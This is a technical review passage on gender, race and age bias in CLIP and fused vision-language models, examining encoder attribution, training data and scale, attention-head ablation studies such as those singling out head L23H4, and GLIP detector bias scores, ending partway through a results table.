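### Why an association belongs to an image-text pair

It is tempting to ask whether CLIP's image encoder or its text encoder holds the stereotype. Similarity scores alone can't answer this. If w is the vector for a woman's photograph, m the vector for a man's and t the vector for a caption, all of length 1, the gap between the two people is

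$$\cos(w,t)-\cos(m,t)=(w-m)\cdot t$$

A gap requires a difference between the photographs and a caption that points partly along that difference.

Consider a hypothetical CLIP whose vectors have only two numbers, the first for hospital work and the second for gender, with positive values meaning female. A woman and a man in the same white coat have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The caption "doctor" is at (1, 0) and the caption "nurse" at (0.96, 0.28). The similarities are then:

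| Photograph | "nurse" | "doctor" | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.94 | 0.80 | nurse |
| Man | 0.60 | 0.80 | doctor |

The bias seems to come from the text encoder, because "nurse" has a female component that it shouldn't have, while the two photographs have the same value for hospital work and differ only in gender. Setting the gender component of "nurse" to zero closes the gap between the woman and the man. But setting the gender component of both photographs to zero also closes it, so closing the gap by changing one encoder's output doesn't prove that the bias came from that encoder.

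The first impression itself depends on how we drew the axes. If we rotate all four vectors clockwise by about 16 degrees, "nurse" moves to (1, 0), the woman to (0.94, 0.35) and the man to (0.60, −0.80), while every similarity stays the same. But if we call the new horizontal axis "nursing", the caption looks neutral and the image encoder appears to be the source of the bias, because the woman's nursing value is 0.94 and the man's is only 0.60. CLIP's training loss depends only on similarities, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

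Debiasing methods show the same ambiguity in real models. *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) reduced skew by adding a learned correction to the image vectors alone. The Bias Prompts method instead removes gender and race directions from the caption vectors alone. When Al Sahili and colleagues applied it to a large model trained on public data, the gender skew for crime labels on FairFace fell from 2.18 to 0.12, but the race skew rose from 2.76 to 4.31. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) compared the two encoders and found that debiasing either one reduced CLIP's gender gap, though debiasing the image encoder reduced it more.

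### What a large multimodal model inherits

An LMM normally keeps CLIP's image encoder and discards its text encoder. In the two-number example, it would receive the vectors for the woman and the man but not the tilted vector for "nurse". Whether it called the woman a nurse would depend on how the connector and language backbone processed her vector. Without the text encoder, Bias Prompts would do nothing for an LMM built on the same image encoder, however well it works in CLIP.

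The image vectors carry demographic information into the LMM. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) identified neurons associated with gender, age and race in the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2. Researchers need tests without captions to find out whether an image encoder also associates those groups with other things.

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran image-only and text-only association tests on CLIP, counting p-values below 0.1 as significant, a looser standard than usual. The image vectors linked men with careers and women with family. The main text-side results were for race and for gender and science, and the science result reversed the usual stereotype, with men closer to the liberal arts. Together with the opposite results for age, this suggests that bias measured with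 captions poorly predicts what an LMM inherits.

Image-only tests also have a weakness, because the attribute pictures can contain people. In the 131-model study, the pleasant pictures included babies and the unpleasant ones included two of Ku Klux Klan rallies, so both the age and the race tests could partly reflect what those pictures show. The babies probably don't explain the age result, since they should have pulled young faces toward "pleasant", but the older faces were closer.

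Discarding the text encoder does not remove every trace of the captions, because the image encoder learned from them too.

### Model size, data quantity and data source

Al Sahili and colleagues also tried to separate three possible influences on these associations. They compared OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on 400 million private image-text pairs, with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction that uses the same training loss. OpenCLIP's training data came from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, in versions with 400 million and 2 billion pairs. The table gives the skew for crime labels, with the race figures averaged over all pairs of racial groups.

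| Model | Training pairs | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP, large | 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
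| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger CLIP model had much less gender skew than the smaller one on both image sets, FairFace and PATA, while the larger OpenCLIP model had more in three of four comparisons. Race skew rose with size in all four OpenCLIP comparisons. In CLIP, it rose on FairFace and fell on PATA. The researchers argue that a larger model picks up more of the regularities in its data, so the effect of size depends on the data.

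That is plausible, but each row has only one trained model, and the large models also divide pictures into smaller patches and take higher-resolution input. Skew can also exaggerate differences when a label is rare. On FairFace, the large OpenCLIP trained on 400 million pairs gave crime labels to only 3% of portraits, compared with 13% for the large CLIP. If the skew refers to crime labels alone, a gender skew of 2.18 at the 3% rate and a skew of 0.23 at the 13% rate are both gaps of about 3 percentage points. By this measure, the gap still shrinks with model size in CLIP (from about 6 points to 3) and grows in OpenCLIP, but only from about 2 points to 3.

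More data did not make OpenCLIP fairer overall. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs raised the crime skew in six of eight comparisons. The paper states that every measure got worse, but its own results contradict this. For example, the gender skew for warmth adjectives on FairFace fell at both model sizes.

Other work also gives little reason to expect that more data will help. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that the link between gender and occupation did not weaken when the training set of a SigLIP model, a close relative of CLIP, grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples. More data may even add associations. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset reproduced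 human impressions of traits that a face can't reveal, such as trustworthiness.

The source of the training data clearly affects bias, but the direction of the effect is less clear. *Data Matters Most* states in its abstract that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. However, its crime results mostly show the reverse when model size and data quantity are held equal. OpenCLIP had more gender skew than CLIP in three of four comparisons and less race skew in three of four.

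A much larger comparison supports the view that size alone is not a remedy. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models. Only one of their two bias tests concerns people. Models classify hair as blond or non-blond in photographs of celebrities, and each model's score is its accuracy on the worst of four groups, typically blond men. Larger models tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.48), but they often also differ from smaller ones in their data and design. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did worse in 16, and scores fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

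The amount of training data correlated somewhat more strongly with the hair-colour score, at 0.57. Sarridis and colleagues also report that in their other test, recognising cars against misleading backgrounds, carefully filtered data improved accuracy by up to 25 points over unfiltered data of similar size. On hair colour, the same two datasets gave almost identical averages, 78.0% and 77.7%.

Filtering can look good or bad depending on the test. Models trained on DFN-5B, a dataset filtered by a neural network, had the best average on hair colour, at 86.2%. Yet in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, the DFN family had the highest association scores, with d about 0.61 higher than for a reference dataset that replaces people's names with a generic token. In that analysis, the choice of dataset was the only significant predictor, ahead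 of architecture, model size and data quantity. But the analysis pooled tests about people with tests about flowers and weapons, so a model that learns every common association more clearly will score higher, and may also be better at recognising blond men.

### How far the captions explain the bias

If the training data matters, the associations should appear in the captions. This was difficult to check without labels for the people in the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic detectors and classifiers to label perceived gender and race across the whole dataset, covering about 200 million people in 108 million images. Of the people detected, 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

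The captions contain strong associations between some groups and crime. Compared with their overall share of the images, men appeared 57% more often with crime-related words, Black people 51% more often and people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often, while White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. The race labels are less certain than the gender labels because two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier.

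The researchers then tested whether such patterns predict the bias of CLIP models trained on the same data. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the captions containing the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with the model's gender association, which they measured by taking the average similarity between the word's text vector and pictures of women, subtracting the average for pictures of men, and dividing by the spread of the similarities. A linear fit had an R² of 0.71 when the pictures used to measure the association came from LAION, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models, and curved fits raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the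 categories appeared with people who weren't White.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from the data. More precisely, the figure is the share of the variation between words that the captions predict. R² would not change if training had doubled the strength of every association, so the result does not show whether CLIP exaggerates the stereotypes in its data. It also does not show which encoder stores them, because the word comes from the captions and the gender from the pictures.

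The result is also a correlation, and only retraining on different data can show that changing the data changes the bias. *FairDeDup* (2024) trained CLIP-style models on the full LAION-400M and on versions with near-duplicates removed. Standard pruning strengthened some biases and weakened others. A modified version that accounted for fairness when choosing what to remove did better than standard pruning in nearly every case.

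## Can bias in the image encoder be pinned to particular heads?

Bias in the image encoder can be traced only partly to particular heads. In one widely studied version of CLIP, a single attention head in the last layer accounts for much of the model's tendency to label female doctors as nurses. But when researchers neutralised that head and three others, about 95% of the gender association measured across 42 occupations remained, and the same approach barely worked for age.

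### Splitting an image vector into head contributions

CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer. Besides the patch vectors, it has an extra vector called the class token, which gathers information from the whole picture and becomes CLIP's image vector. Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both add to the class token without overwriting it, so its final value is a running total. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote this total as

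$$v(x)=Pz_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}(x)+\sum_{l}m_l(x)$$

where v(x) is the image vector of picture x, z₀ is the starting value of the class token, and P is the projection into the space that images and captions share. The term c with subscripts l and h is what head h in layer l adds, after projection, and m is what the feed-forward block in layer l adds. (The encoder also rescales the total before projecting it, and the researchers fold that scaling into each term.)

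CLIP matches pictures to captions with a dot product, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each head therefore makes its own measurable contribution to the match with any caption. Take a woman w and a man m in the same white coat, and let t be the vector of a caption. Apart from scaling by the length of each image vector, a head's share of the gap between the two people is

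$$g_{l,h}=\big(c_{l,h}(w)-c_{l,h}(m)\big)\cdot\big(t_{\text{nurse}}-t_{\text{doctor}}\big)$$

A positive value means the head moves the woman's picture further toward "nurse" than it moves the man's. Even a small contribution can change the label, because CLIP picks the caption with the highest score. Suppose the woman's picture favours "nurse" over "doctor" by 0.005, with one head contributing +0.008 to that lead and everything else contributing −0.003. If a researcher replaces the head's output with its average over many pictures, which contributes +0.001, the lead becomes −0.002 and the label changes to "doctor".

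This arithmetic counts only what a head adds directly to the final vector. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that it omits what later layers do with the head's output. An early head that first detects a face could be essential and still have a direct contribution near zero.

Direct contributions are concentrated at the end of the network. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all feed-forward blocks in ViT-L-14 with their averages, the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. They also averaged the contributions of the attention layers, starting from the first, and this made little difference until they reached the last four. That leaves 64 of the model's 384 heads to explain.

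### Giving each head a label

To find out what those heads respond to, Gandelsman and colleagues devised an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a head's outputs for many pictures and 3,498 short image descriptions, most written by ChatGPT. It selects the description whose direction captures the most variation in the outputs, then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions. It repeats this until the selected descriptions, usually 60, account for most of the head's variation. When the researchers kept only these directions in the 64 late heads and replaced everything else with its average, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy.

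Some heads have an obvious theme. One head's top descriptions are a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. The top two descriptions for head L21H2 (layer 21, head 2, counting from zero) are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", followed by energetic children, dogs and a baby. Other heads have no clear theme, and every label depends on the list of candidate descriptions.

Such a label shows that the head encodes gender, but not that it links women to nursing.

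Labels can still identify heads worth removing. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ViT-L-14 often misclassifies birds shown against the wrong habitat. Replacing the output of each head labelled as a location head with its average across images raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries, so some of the gain did not depend on the labels.

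### Four gender heads in CLIP

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, applied this approach to demographic bias. They tested a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs on FACET, the benchmark of people at work that Hirota and colleagues also examined. They dropped ten categories that attracted too many predictions, such as "student" and "patient", which left 25,416 pictures of people in 42 occupations. The model classified the occupation correctly in 64.30% of them.

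To rank the heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over all pictures of people in a given occupation. They then measured the cosine similarity between that average and text vectors for the occupation and for "male", "female" and "non-binary", each averaged over five phrasings. A head became a candidate if, for at least one occupation, its highest gender similarity exceeded the second highest by a set margin and its similarity to the occupation exceeded a minimum. The researchers tried 2,400 pairs of these thresholds, each time replacing the selected heads' outputs with average values, and kept the pair that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy.

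As a separate check, they added the 42 occupations and six demographic groups to TextSpan's candidate descriptions. A demographic term among a head's top 20 descriptions would support the ranking.

They measured bias with Cramér's V, which compares the labels given to women and men who have the same true occupation. If O is the number of pictures of gender g that receive label k, and E is the number expected if labels did not depend on gender, then for N pictures of women and men

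$$\chi^2=\sum_{g,k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

V is 0 when women and men receive the same mix of labels and 1 when they never share a label. It was highest for nurses, at 0.450, and second highest for doctors, at 0.399. By this test, 19 of the 42 occupations had statistically significant gender gaps and seven had significant age gaps.

The search selected four gender heads: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. The researchers replaced each head's contribution with its average over the evaluation pictures. As a control, they repeated this with ten separate random draws of heads from the same layers.

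| Attribute | Heads averaged | V before | V after | V after, random heads | Accuracy after | Accuracy after, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 ± 0.002 | 64.72% | 64.16% |
| Age | 3 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 ± 0.001 | 64.50% | 63.87% |

For gender, the reduction of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random draws, and accuracy rose slightly. The chosen heads clearly function differently from typical heads in those layers.

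### What happened to doctors and nurses

The effect was much larger for doctors than overall. The original model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

| Heads averaged | V for doctors | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
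| L21H2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 37.8% | 38.9% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

Averaging head L23H4 alone achieved 87% of the reduction from averaging all four heads, and women accounted for nearly all the change. The model still labelled more than half of the female doctors as nurses, but the gap between women and men in that error rate shrank from 38.8 to 18.6 percentage points.

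The heads' effects overlap, so the 87% is not L23H4's exclusive share. Averaging the four heads one at a time gives reductions in V that add up to 0.246, but averaging them all together reduces V by only 0.187. Averaging L21H2 alone lowers V by 0.044, but when L23H4 is already averaged, adding L21H2 and the other two heads lowers V by only another 0.025.

L23H4 also matters for craftsmen. When all four heads were averaged, the share of female craftsmen labelled correctly rose from 31.6% to 41.1%, and fewer were mislabelled as sellers. The share of male craftsmen labelled correctly fell from 41.5% to 38.6%, so the gap closed partly because the model got worse at recognising men.

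Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 points for nurses. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender gaps, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. Accuracy on nurses may have fallen because gender had been a useful clue for recognising female nurses, whom the original model identified 83.1% of the time, compared with 44.9% for male nurses. This explanation is likelier than the paper's, which is that nurse accuracy had been inflated because the model labelled female doctors as nurses. Nurse accuracy is the share of actual nurses whom the model labels correctly, so mislabelled doctors can't raise it.

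Yasser and colleagues reply that they use ablation to diagnose bias and do not propose it as a repair. That fairly answers the complaint that errors moved from one job to another. The shift in errors also supports part of their claim, since it shows that the model had been using the output of these heads.

### How strong is the case for localisation?

The share of the bias that these heads explain is uncertain. V fell by 5%, but some of the remaining 95% may not be bias. The paper defines V, when describing the threshold search, as an average over occupations with significant gaps. The headline figure of 0.381 can't be such an average, because even the five highest occupational values average only 0.336. If it instead pools all the pictures, even a perfect classifier would score above zero. For example, the gender-labelled craftsmen in FACET include 598 men and 158 women, so a correct classifier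 would label more men than women as craftsmen. The heads could then account for more than 5% of the actual bias.

The tuning is also a concern, because the researchers chose the thresholds based on V for the same pictures they used for the final result. They reply that alignment with words determines which heads qualify, while the search only sets thresholds. This is a weak defence, because the thresholds determine how many heads are selected and which ones. Their random control is a better answer, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the selected heads came from the best of 2,400 settings, while the random heads weren't chosen for their results.

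A rough calculation suggests that tuning alone did not produce the gender result. If random changes in V follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 independent tries would typically lower V by about 0.007, well short of 0.019. But tuning could have exaggerated the effect, and a test on new pictures would show by how much. Averaging each of the other 15 heads in the last layer separately would also help, because each random set contained one last-layer head, so ten draws would on average have covered only seven or eight of them.

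Yasser and colleagues also searched only the late layers. They explain that averaging earlier heads has little measurable effect because those heads' contributions hardly vary between pictures, but they acknowledge that the search could miss heads that pass demographic information forward. So L23H4 may be where gender information reaches the final vector, after earlier layers have extracted it from the face, hair and clothes. The experiment shows where the model uses the information, but gives little evidence of where the association was first introduced.

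The experiment also can't distinguish a biased association from plain gender information. L23H4's TextSpan descriptions in this study include "A photo of a woman" and "Gender male". As in the two-number example, removing gender from the image vectors can narrow the gap no matter where in the model the stereotype is.

The ranking has a related weakness because it averages each head's output over everyone in an occupation. A head could look "female" for nurses simply because most of the nurses pictured are women. The ranking also measures a head's average direction, whereas ablation keeps the overall average and removes the differences between pictures. A head that leans equally toward "man" in every picture could therefore rank highly, even though ablating it has no effect. This might be why ablating L22H14 had almost no effect for doctors. Gandelsman and colleagues' top descriptions for that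 head are about silver, white, and light and shadow.

### Why gender and age came out differently

The age search selected L21H5, L22H4 and, again, L23H4. Averaging them barely changed V overall and did not help security guards, the occupation with the largest age gap. The model's recognition rate rose from 89.3% to 89.9% for young guards and stayed at 44.8% for older ones, while V for guards rose from 0.238 to 0.247. Small changes mean little here because there were only 29 older guards, so a single picture shifts their recognition rate by 3.4 percentage points.

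Averaging the age heads lowered V for gender by 0.015, far more than it lowered V for age. Most of the drop for gender came from L23H4, which seems to respond to several characteristics of people.

Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model spreads age information across more of the network, but they don't rule out that their ranking is just worse at finding it. There was also less age bias to reduce. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* found the opposite pattern using a different method and a smaller CLIP. It used sparse autoencoders to split the model's image vectors into many separate features. Switching off age features reduced age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random features, while switching off gender features did no better than switching off random ones (10.5 against 10.6). Whether gender is easier to localise than age may therefore depend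 on the model and the method.

### Locate-Then-Correct

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose heads by looking at the model's mistakes. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, starts with the occupations that have the largest gender gaps. For each picture, it pairs the correct occupation with one stereotyped for the other gender, such as pilot with flight attendant, and finds the head that contributes most to the model's choice between them. It classes heads as spurious if they matter more when the model is wrong, and as job-related if they matter more when it is right.

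The method then replaces the spurious heads' outputs with their averages, as Yasser and colleagues did, and strengthens the job-related heads, a step called knowledge injection. To strengthen them, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the two occupations, CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction, and the method doubles the part of each head's output that lies along that direction.

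The researchers tested this on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures showing both women and men in 177 occupations. They used 25 occupations to choose the heads and the other 152 for testing, whereas Yasser and colleagues' study has no such separation. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between pictures of women and pictures of men. They averaged this difference over all the test occupations or over the ten where the original model had the largest gaps.

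| Edit | ViT-B/16, all | ViT-B/16, worst ten | ViT-L/14, all | ViT-L/14, worst ten | ViT-H/14, all | ViT-H/14, worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 74.0 | 12.9 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 67.7 |
| Average spurious heads | 10.9 | 43.9 | 10.7 | 43.7 | 12.4 | 59.5 |
| Strengthen job heads | 10.7 | 18.2 | 10.3 | 24.8 | 10.6 | 30.3 |
| Both edits | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| Both edits, random heads | 12.2 | 30.5 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 |

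The largest improvements come from strengthening evidence about the job. In ViT-L/14, removing the spurious heads' variation lowers the worst-ten gap by 11 points, while strengthening the job heads lowers it by about 30. A model can rely less on gender because it better detects objects such as a stethoscope or desk, even if gender remains as visible as before. Strengthening the job heads is therefore useful for debiasing but provides little evidence about where the bias was.

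The worst-ten figures also need care because the researchers picked those occupations for the original model's poor results on them, so almost any disturbance might narrow the gaps. Applying both edits to random heads did narrow them, and in ViT-L/14 it reduced the worst-ten gap more than averaging the heads identified as spurious did. Over all occupations, though, random edits made ViT-L/14 more biased (14.6, up from 12.9), while averaging the spurious heads made it less biased. The overall figures are therefore better evidence that the method found the right heads, although averaging random heads, without the other edit, would be a more direct control.

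The top spurious head in ViT-L/14 was L23H4. Two teams therefore found the same head using different images and different selection rules, apparently in the same trained model, since the published TextSpan labels match. This agreement supports L23H4's role more strongly than anything in either study alone, and tuning is unlikely to explain why the head was selected.

On Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues could also separate heads that represented the background from heads that linked backgrounds to types of bird. For gender, their method found that the heads that represented gender were the same ones that linked it to jobs. They suggest the results differ because a background fills more of the picture than the features that indicate gender.

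The spurious heads also had some effect beyond occupations. When the researchers averaged the same heads and searched the FairFace portraits for terms such as "evil" and "friendly", gender skew in the top 1,000 results fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14. As in the occupation test, skew fell most in the smallest model. That might mean smaller encoders concentrate gender in fewer heads, but three models are too few to establish it.

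### Pruning the most consistent heads

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) asked whether the heads with the clearest roles also contribute to bias, rather than searching for gender heads. For each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models, they took TextSpan's top five descriptions and had ChatGPT name the shared concept. Three other language models then judged whether each description fitted that concept. A head's score, from 0 to 5, was the number of descriptions that all three judged to fit.

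The researchers disabled every head that scored 5. In the LAION-trained ViT-L-14, these were 21 of the 64 late heads, with labels such as "Locations", "Colors" and "Animals". They included only one of the four gender heads from Yasser and colleagues' study, L23H4, which was labelled "People". Accuracy at recognising the country where a photograph was taken fell from 26.41% to 16.38%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100's 100 object categories fell from 83.37% to 80.07%.

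To measure bias, the researchers searched FairFace for 104 occupations and calculated the skew of the top 900 results. As usually defined, the gender score is 100 times the natural logarithm of twice the over-represented gender's share, so an even split scores 0.

| Model | Gender skew, before | Gender skew, after | Race skew, before | Race skew, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 41.24 | 41.11 | 61.75 | 60.47 |
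| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 21.35 | 20.97 | 49.20 | 48.32 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 40.19 | 38.21 | 64.61 | 55.55 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 43.55 | 43.11 | 59.21 | 56.72 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 34.70 | 32.23 | 59.28 | 59.75 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 43.02 | 39.17 | 61.92 | 55.59 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads CLIP most needs for good performance are also the main contributors to its social bias, but their results don't support "main". Gender skew fell by between 0.3% and 9%, and race skew rose slightly in one model. The largest gender reduction, from 43.02 to 39.17, means the over-represented gender's share fell from roughly 77% to 74%. On a second dataset, where gender skew was much lower, it fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in one model and rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in another.

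Madasu and colleagues also used no random control in their bias tests, although they used one for accuracy. Disabling a third of the late heads may make search results noisier, and that noise alone could make them more balanced. Even a single random control can mislead. When Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, removed random heads from two text-only language models, the rate of unfair answers ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 depending on which heads were removed. Removing the heads selected as biased did not reduce unfairness compared with ten random draws. Those models and that selection method differ from the ones in CLIP studies, and Yasser and colleagues' random draws varied far less, but Madasu and colleagues have no random draws to compare their bias results with.

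The claimed trade-off between performance and fairness may also come from disabling so many different heads at once. Yasser and colleagues averaged only four heads and saw accuracy rise slightly, though on a different task. Repeating Madasu and colleagues' tests with only L23H4, the "People" head, disabled would show whether that head causes the fall in skew while the location and object heads cause the fall in accuracy.

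### Do the studies agree?

All three studies single out L23H4 in the LAION-trained ViT-L-14, though Madasu and colleagues identify it only as a head with a clear role. The studies report compatible results on how concentrated the bias is, but their measures differ too much to combine into one figure.

| Study | Heads disabled or averaged in ViT-L-14 | Measure of gender bias | Before | After | Reduction |
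|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasser and colleagues | 4 | Cramér's V | 0.381 | 0.362 | 5% |
| Yeo and colleagues, averaging only | Spurious heads, led by L23H4 | Mean accuracy gap, all test occupations | 12.9 | 10.7 | 17% |
| Madasu and colleagues | 21 | Skew of search results | 43.02 | 39.17 | 9% |

The evidence is consistent with one head strongly affecting a few stereotyped decisions, such as choosing between doctor and nurse, while most of the measured association depends on something else. Other heads that also encode gender may contribute, as may the text vectors, which none of these head edits changed.

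The finding may not carry over to LLaVA in this form. Head numbers are specific to each trained network, and Madasu and colleagues report the label "Objects" for L23H4 in OpenAI's ViT-L-14, a close relative of LLaVA's encoder. In addition, Yasser and colleagues changed only the final vector built from the class token, which LLaVA does not use, so the same edit would not change its answers.

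## Which side contributes more when image and text are fused inside the model?

Findings differ on which side contributes more to bias in models that fuse image and text. The earliest work suggested that language did. In the most detailed measurement, made on an object detector, the image side contributed about twice as much as the language side. But that ratio depends heavily on what the researchers changed on each side. About two-thirds of the detector's bias score also remained after they masked every person in the pictures.

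In a fused model, words and image regions influence each other's vectors before the model produces an output, while CLIP only compares two finished vectors. Researchers can change the image or the text separately and see which change reduces the bias more.

### Two early answers

*Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) extended the embedding association test to two fused models, ViLBERT and VisualBERT. In these models a word's vector depends on the picture beside it, so "lawyer" has a different vector next to a photograph of a male lawyer than next to one of a female lawyer. The researchers collected 10,228 images to go with the words of existing bias tests.

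They first tested whether visual evidence against a stereotype weakens it, by comparing "woman" only with pictures of women in each occupation and "man" only with pictures of men. ViLBERT's effect size for gender and occupation was 1.81, almost the same as the 1.82 they got by pooling pictures of both genders. VisualBERT's was 1.07, compared with 0.98 with the pooled pictures.

Next they measured how much the associations of "man" and "woman" changed between pictures that support the stereotype and pictures that counter it. On the occupation test, with pictures from Google Images, the effect size of this change was 0.01 for ViLBERT and 0.13 for VisualBERT. Most results across all their tests were not significant, and they concluded that the biases come mostly from language.

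However, some of their results suggest that the image contributes more. When they took the occupation pictures from Conceptual Captions, which is part of ViLBERT's training data, the effect size of the change was 1.80. The method may also overstate language's contribution, because it reads vectors from the models' text output, where the word has the most direct influence.

Ross and colleagues softened their conclusion in the version they published in 2021, which covers four models. They added a test that hides either the relevant words or the people in the picture and measures the remaining bias. In the three models where they could do both, 8 of 18 gender tests were significant with the words hidden and the same number with the people hidden, so the gender counts favour neither side. They still concluded that both sides contribute, language more than images, though the balance differs between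 models.

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, studied another fused model, VL-BERT. They gave it captions such as "The woman is carrying a purse" with the object's name hidden, and recorded the probability it assigned to the missing word. For an object E, the bias from the caption is

$$B(E)=\ln\frac{P(E\mid\text{woman})}{P(E\mid\text{man})}$$

averaged over pictures that contain the object. If the model gives "purse" a probability of 30% after "woman" and 10% after "man", B is ln 3, or about 1.1. To measure the bias from the picture, they wrote "person" in the caption and compared pictures of women with pictures of men.

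In both tests, the model associated purses and aprons with women, and briefcases and beer with men. It showed little gender difference for suits or wine in either test. The caption and the picture therefore seem to bias the model in the same direction for the same objects. Sometimes the model even followed the stereotype rather than the object visible in the picture.

Srinivasan and Bisk describe these biases as compounding, but they did not measure how the two combine. That would require separate results for caption and picture pairs that agree about gender and pairs that conflict. They also used only 12 pictures per object, six of women and six of men, so other differences between the photographs could have affected the visual scores. Their larger test, on 40 objects, used text alone.

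### The GLIP detector and its bias score

Weng and colleagues compared the two sides using a single model and a single score. They chose GLIP, an object detector that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, designed to find whatever objects the user lists. The user supplies a photograph and a text such as "person. bicycle. car." An image encoder produces a vector for each region of the photograph, and a text encoder based on BERT produces a vector for each word. If the rows of O are the region vectors and the rows of P are the word vectors, the matching scores are

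$$S=OP^{\top}$$

GLIP reports a bicycle where an image region matches the word "bicycle" strongly enough. Before this matching, a fusion module passes information between the regions and the words over several layers, so the region vectors come to depend on the list of objects and the word vectors on the photograph.

Weng and colleagues looked at GLIP's false positives, the objects it reports that aren't there. Their bias score adds up the gaps between pictures of men and pictures of women:

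$$\text{Bias}=\sum_{\text{objects}}\big|\text{FPR}(\text{object},\text{men})-\text{FPR}(\text{object},\text{women})\big|$$

FPR is the false-positive rate. If GLIP wrongly detects a handbag in 8% of pictures of women without one and 3% of pictures of men without one, handbags add 0.05 to the score.

On MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the score was 1.434 over 66 objects, an average gap of about 2 percentage points per object. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, a smaller collection with 20 categories, the score was 0.763, or about 4 points per category. GLIP more often falsely detected furniture and pets in pictures of women, and vehicles in pictures of men.

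### Masking people and replacing words

The researchers then removed gender information from each side in turn. They masked the pixels showing people in the images, and replaced "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text.

They also used attention heads as mediators, measuring the indirect effect of each input change through a given module. The indirect effect grew as they added more heads, starting with the earliest layers and moving to later ones. The table shows the results for the two input changes and for the heads in the fusion module.

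| Change | MSCOCO score | Reduction | PASCAL-SENTENCE score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | | 0.763 | |
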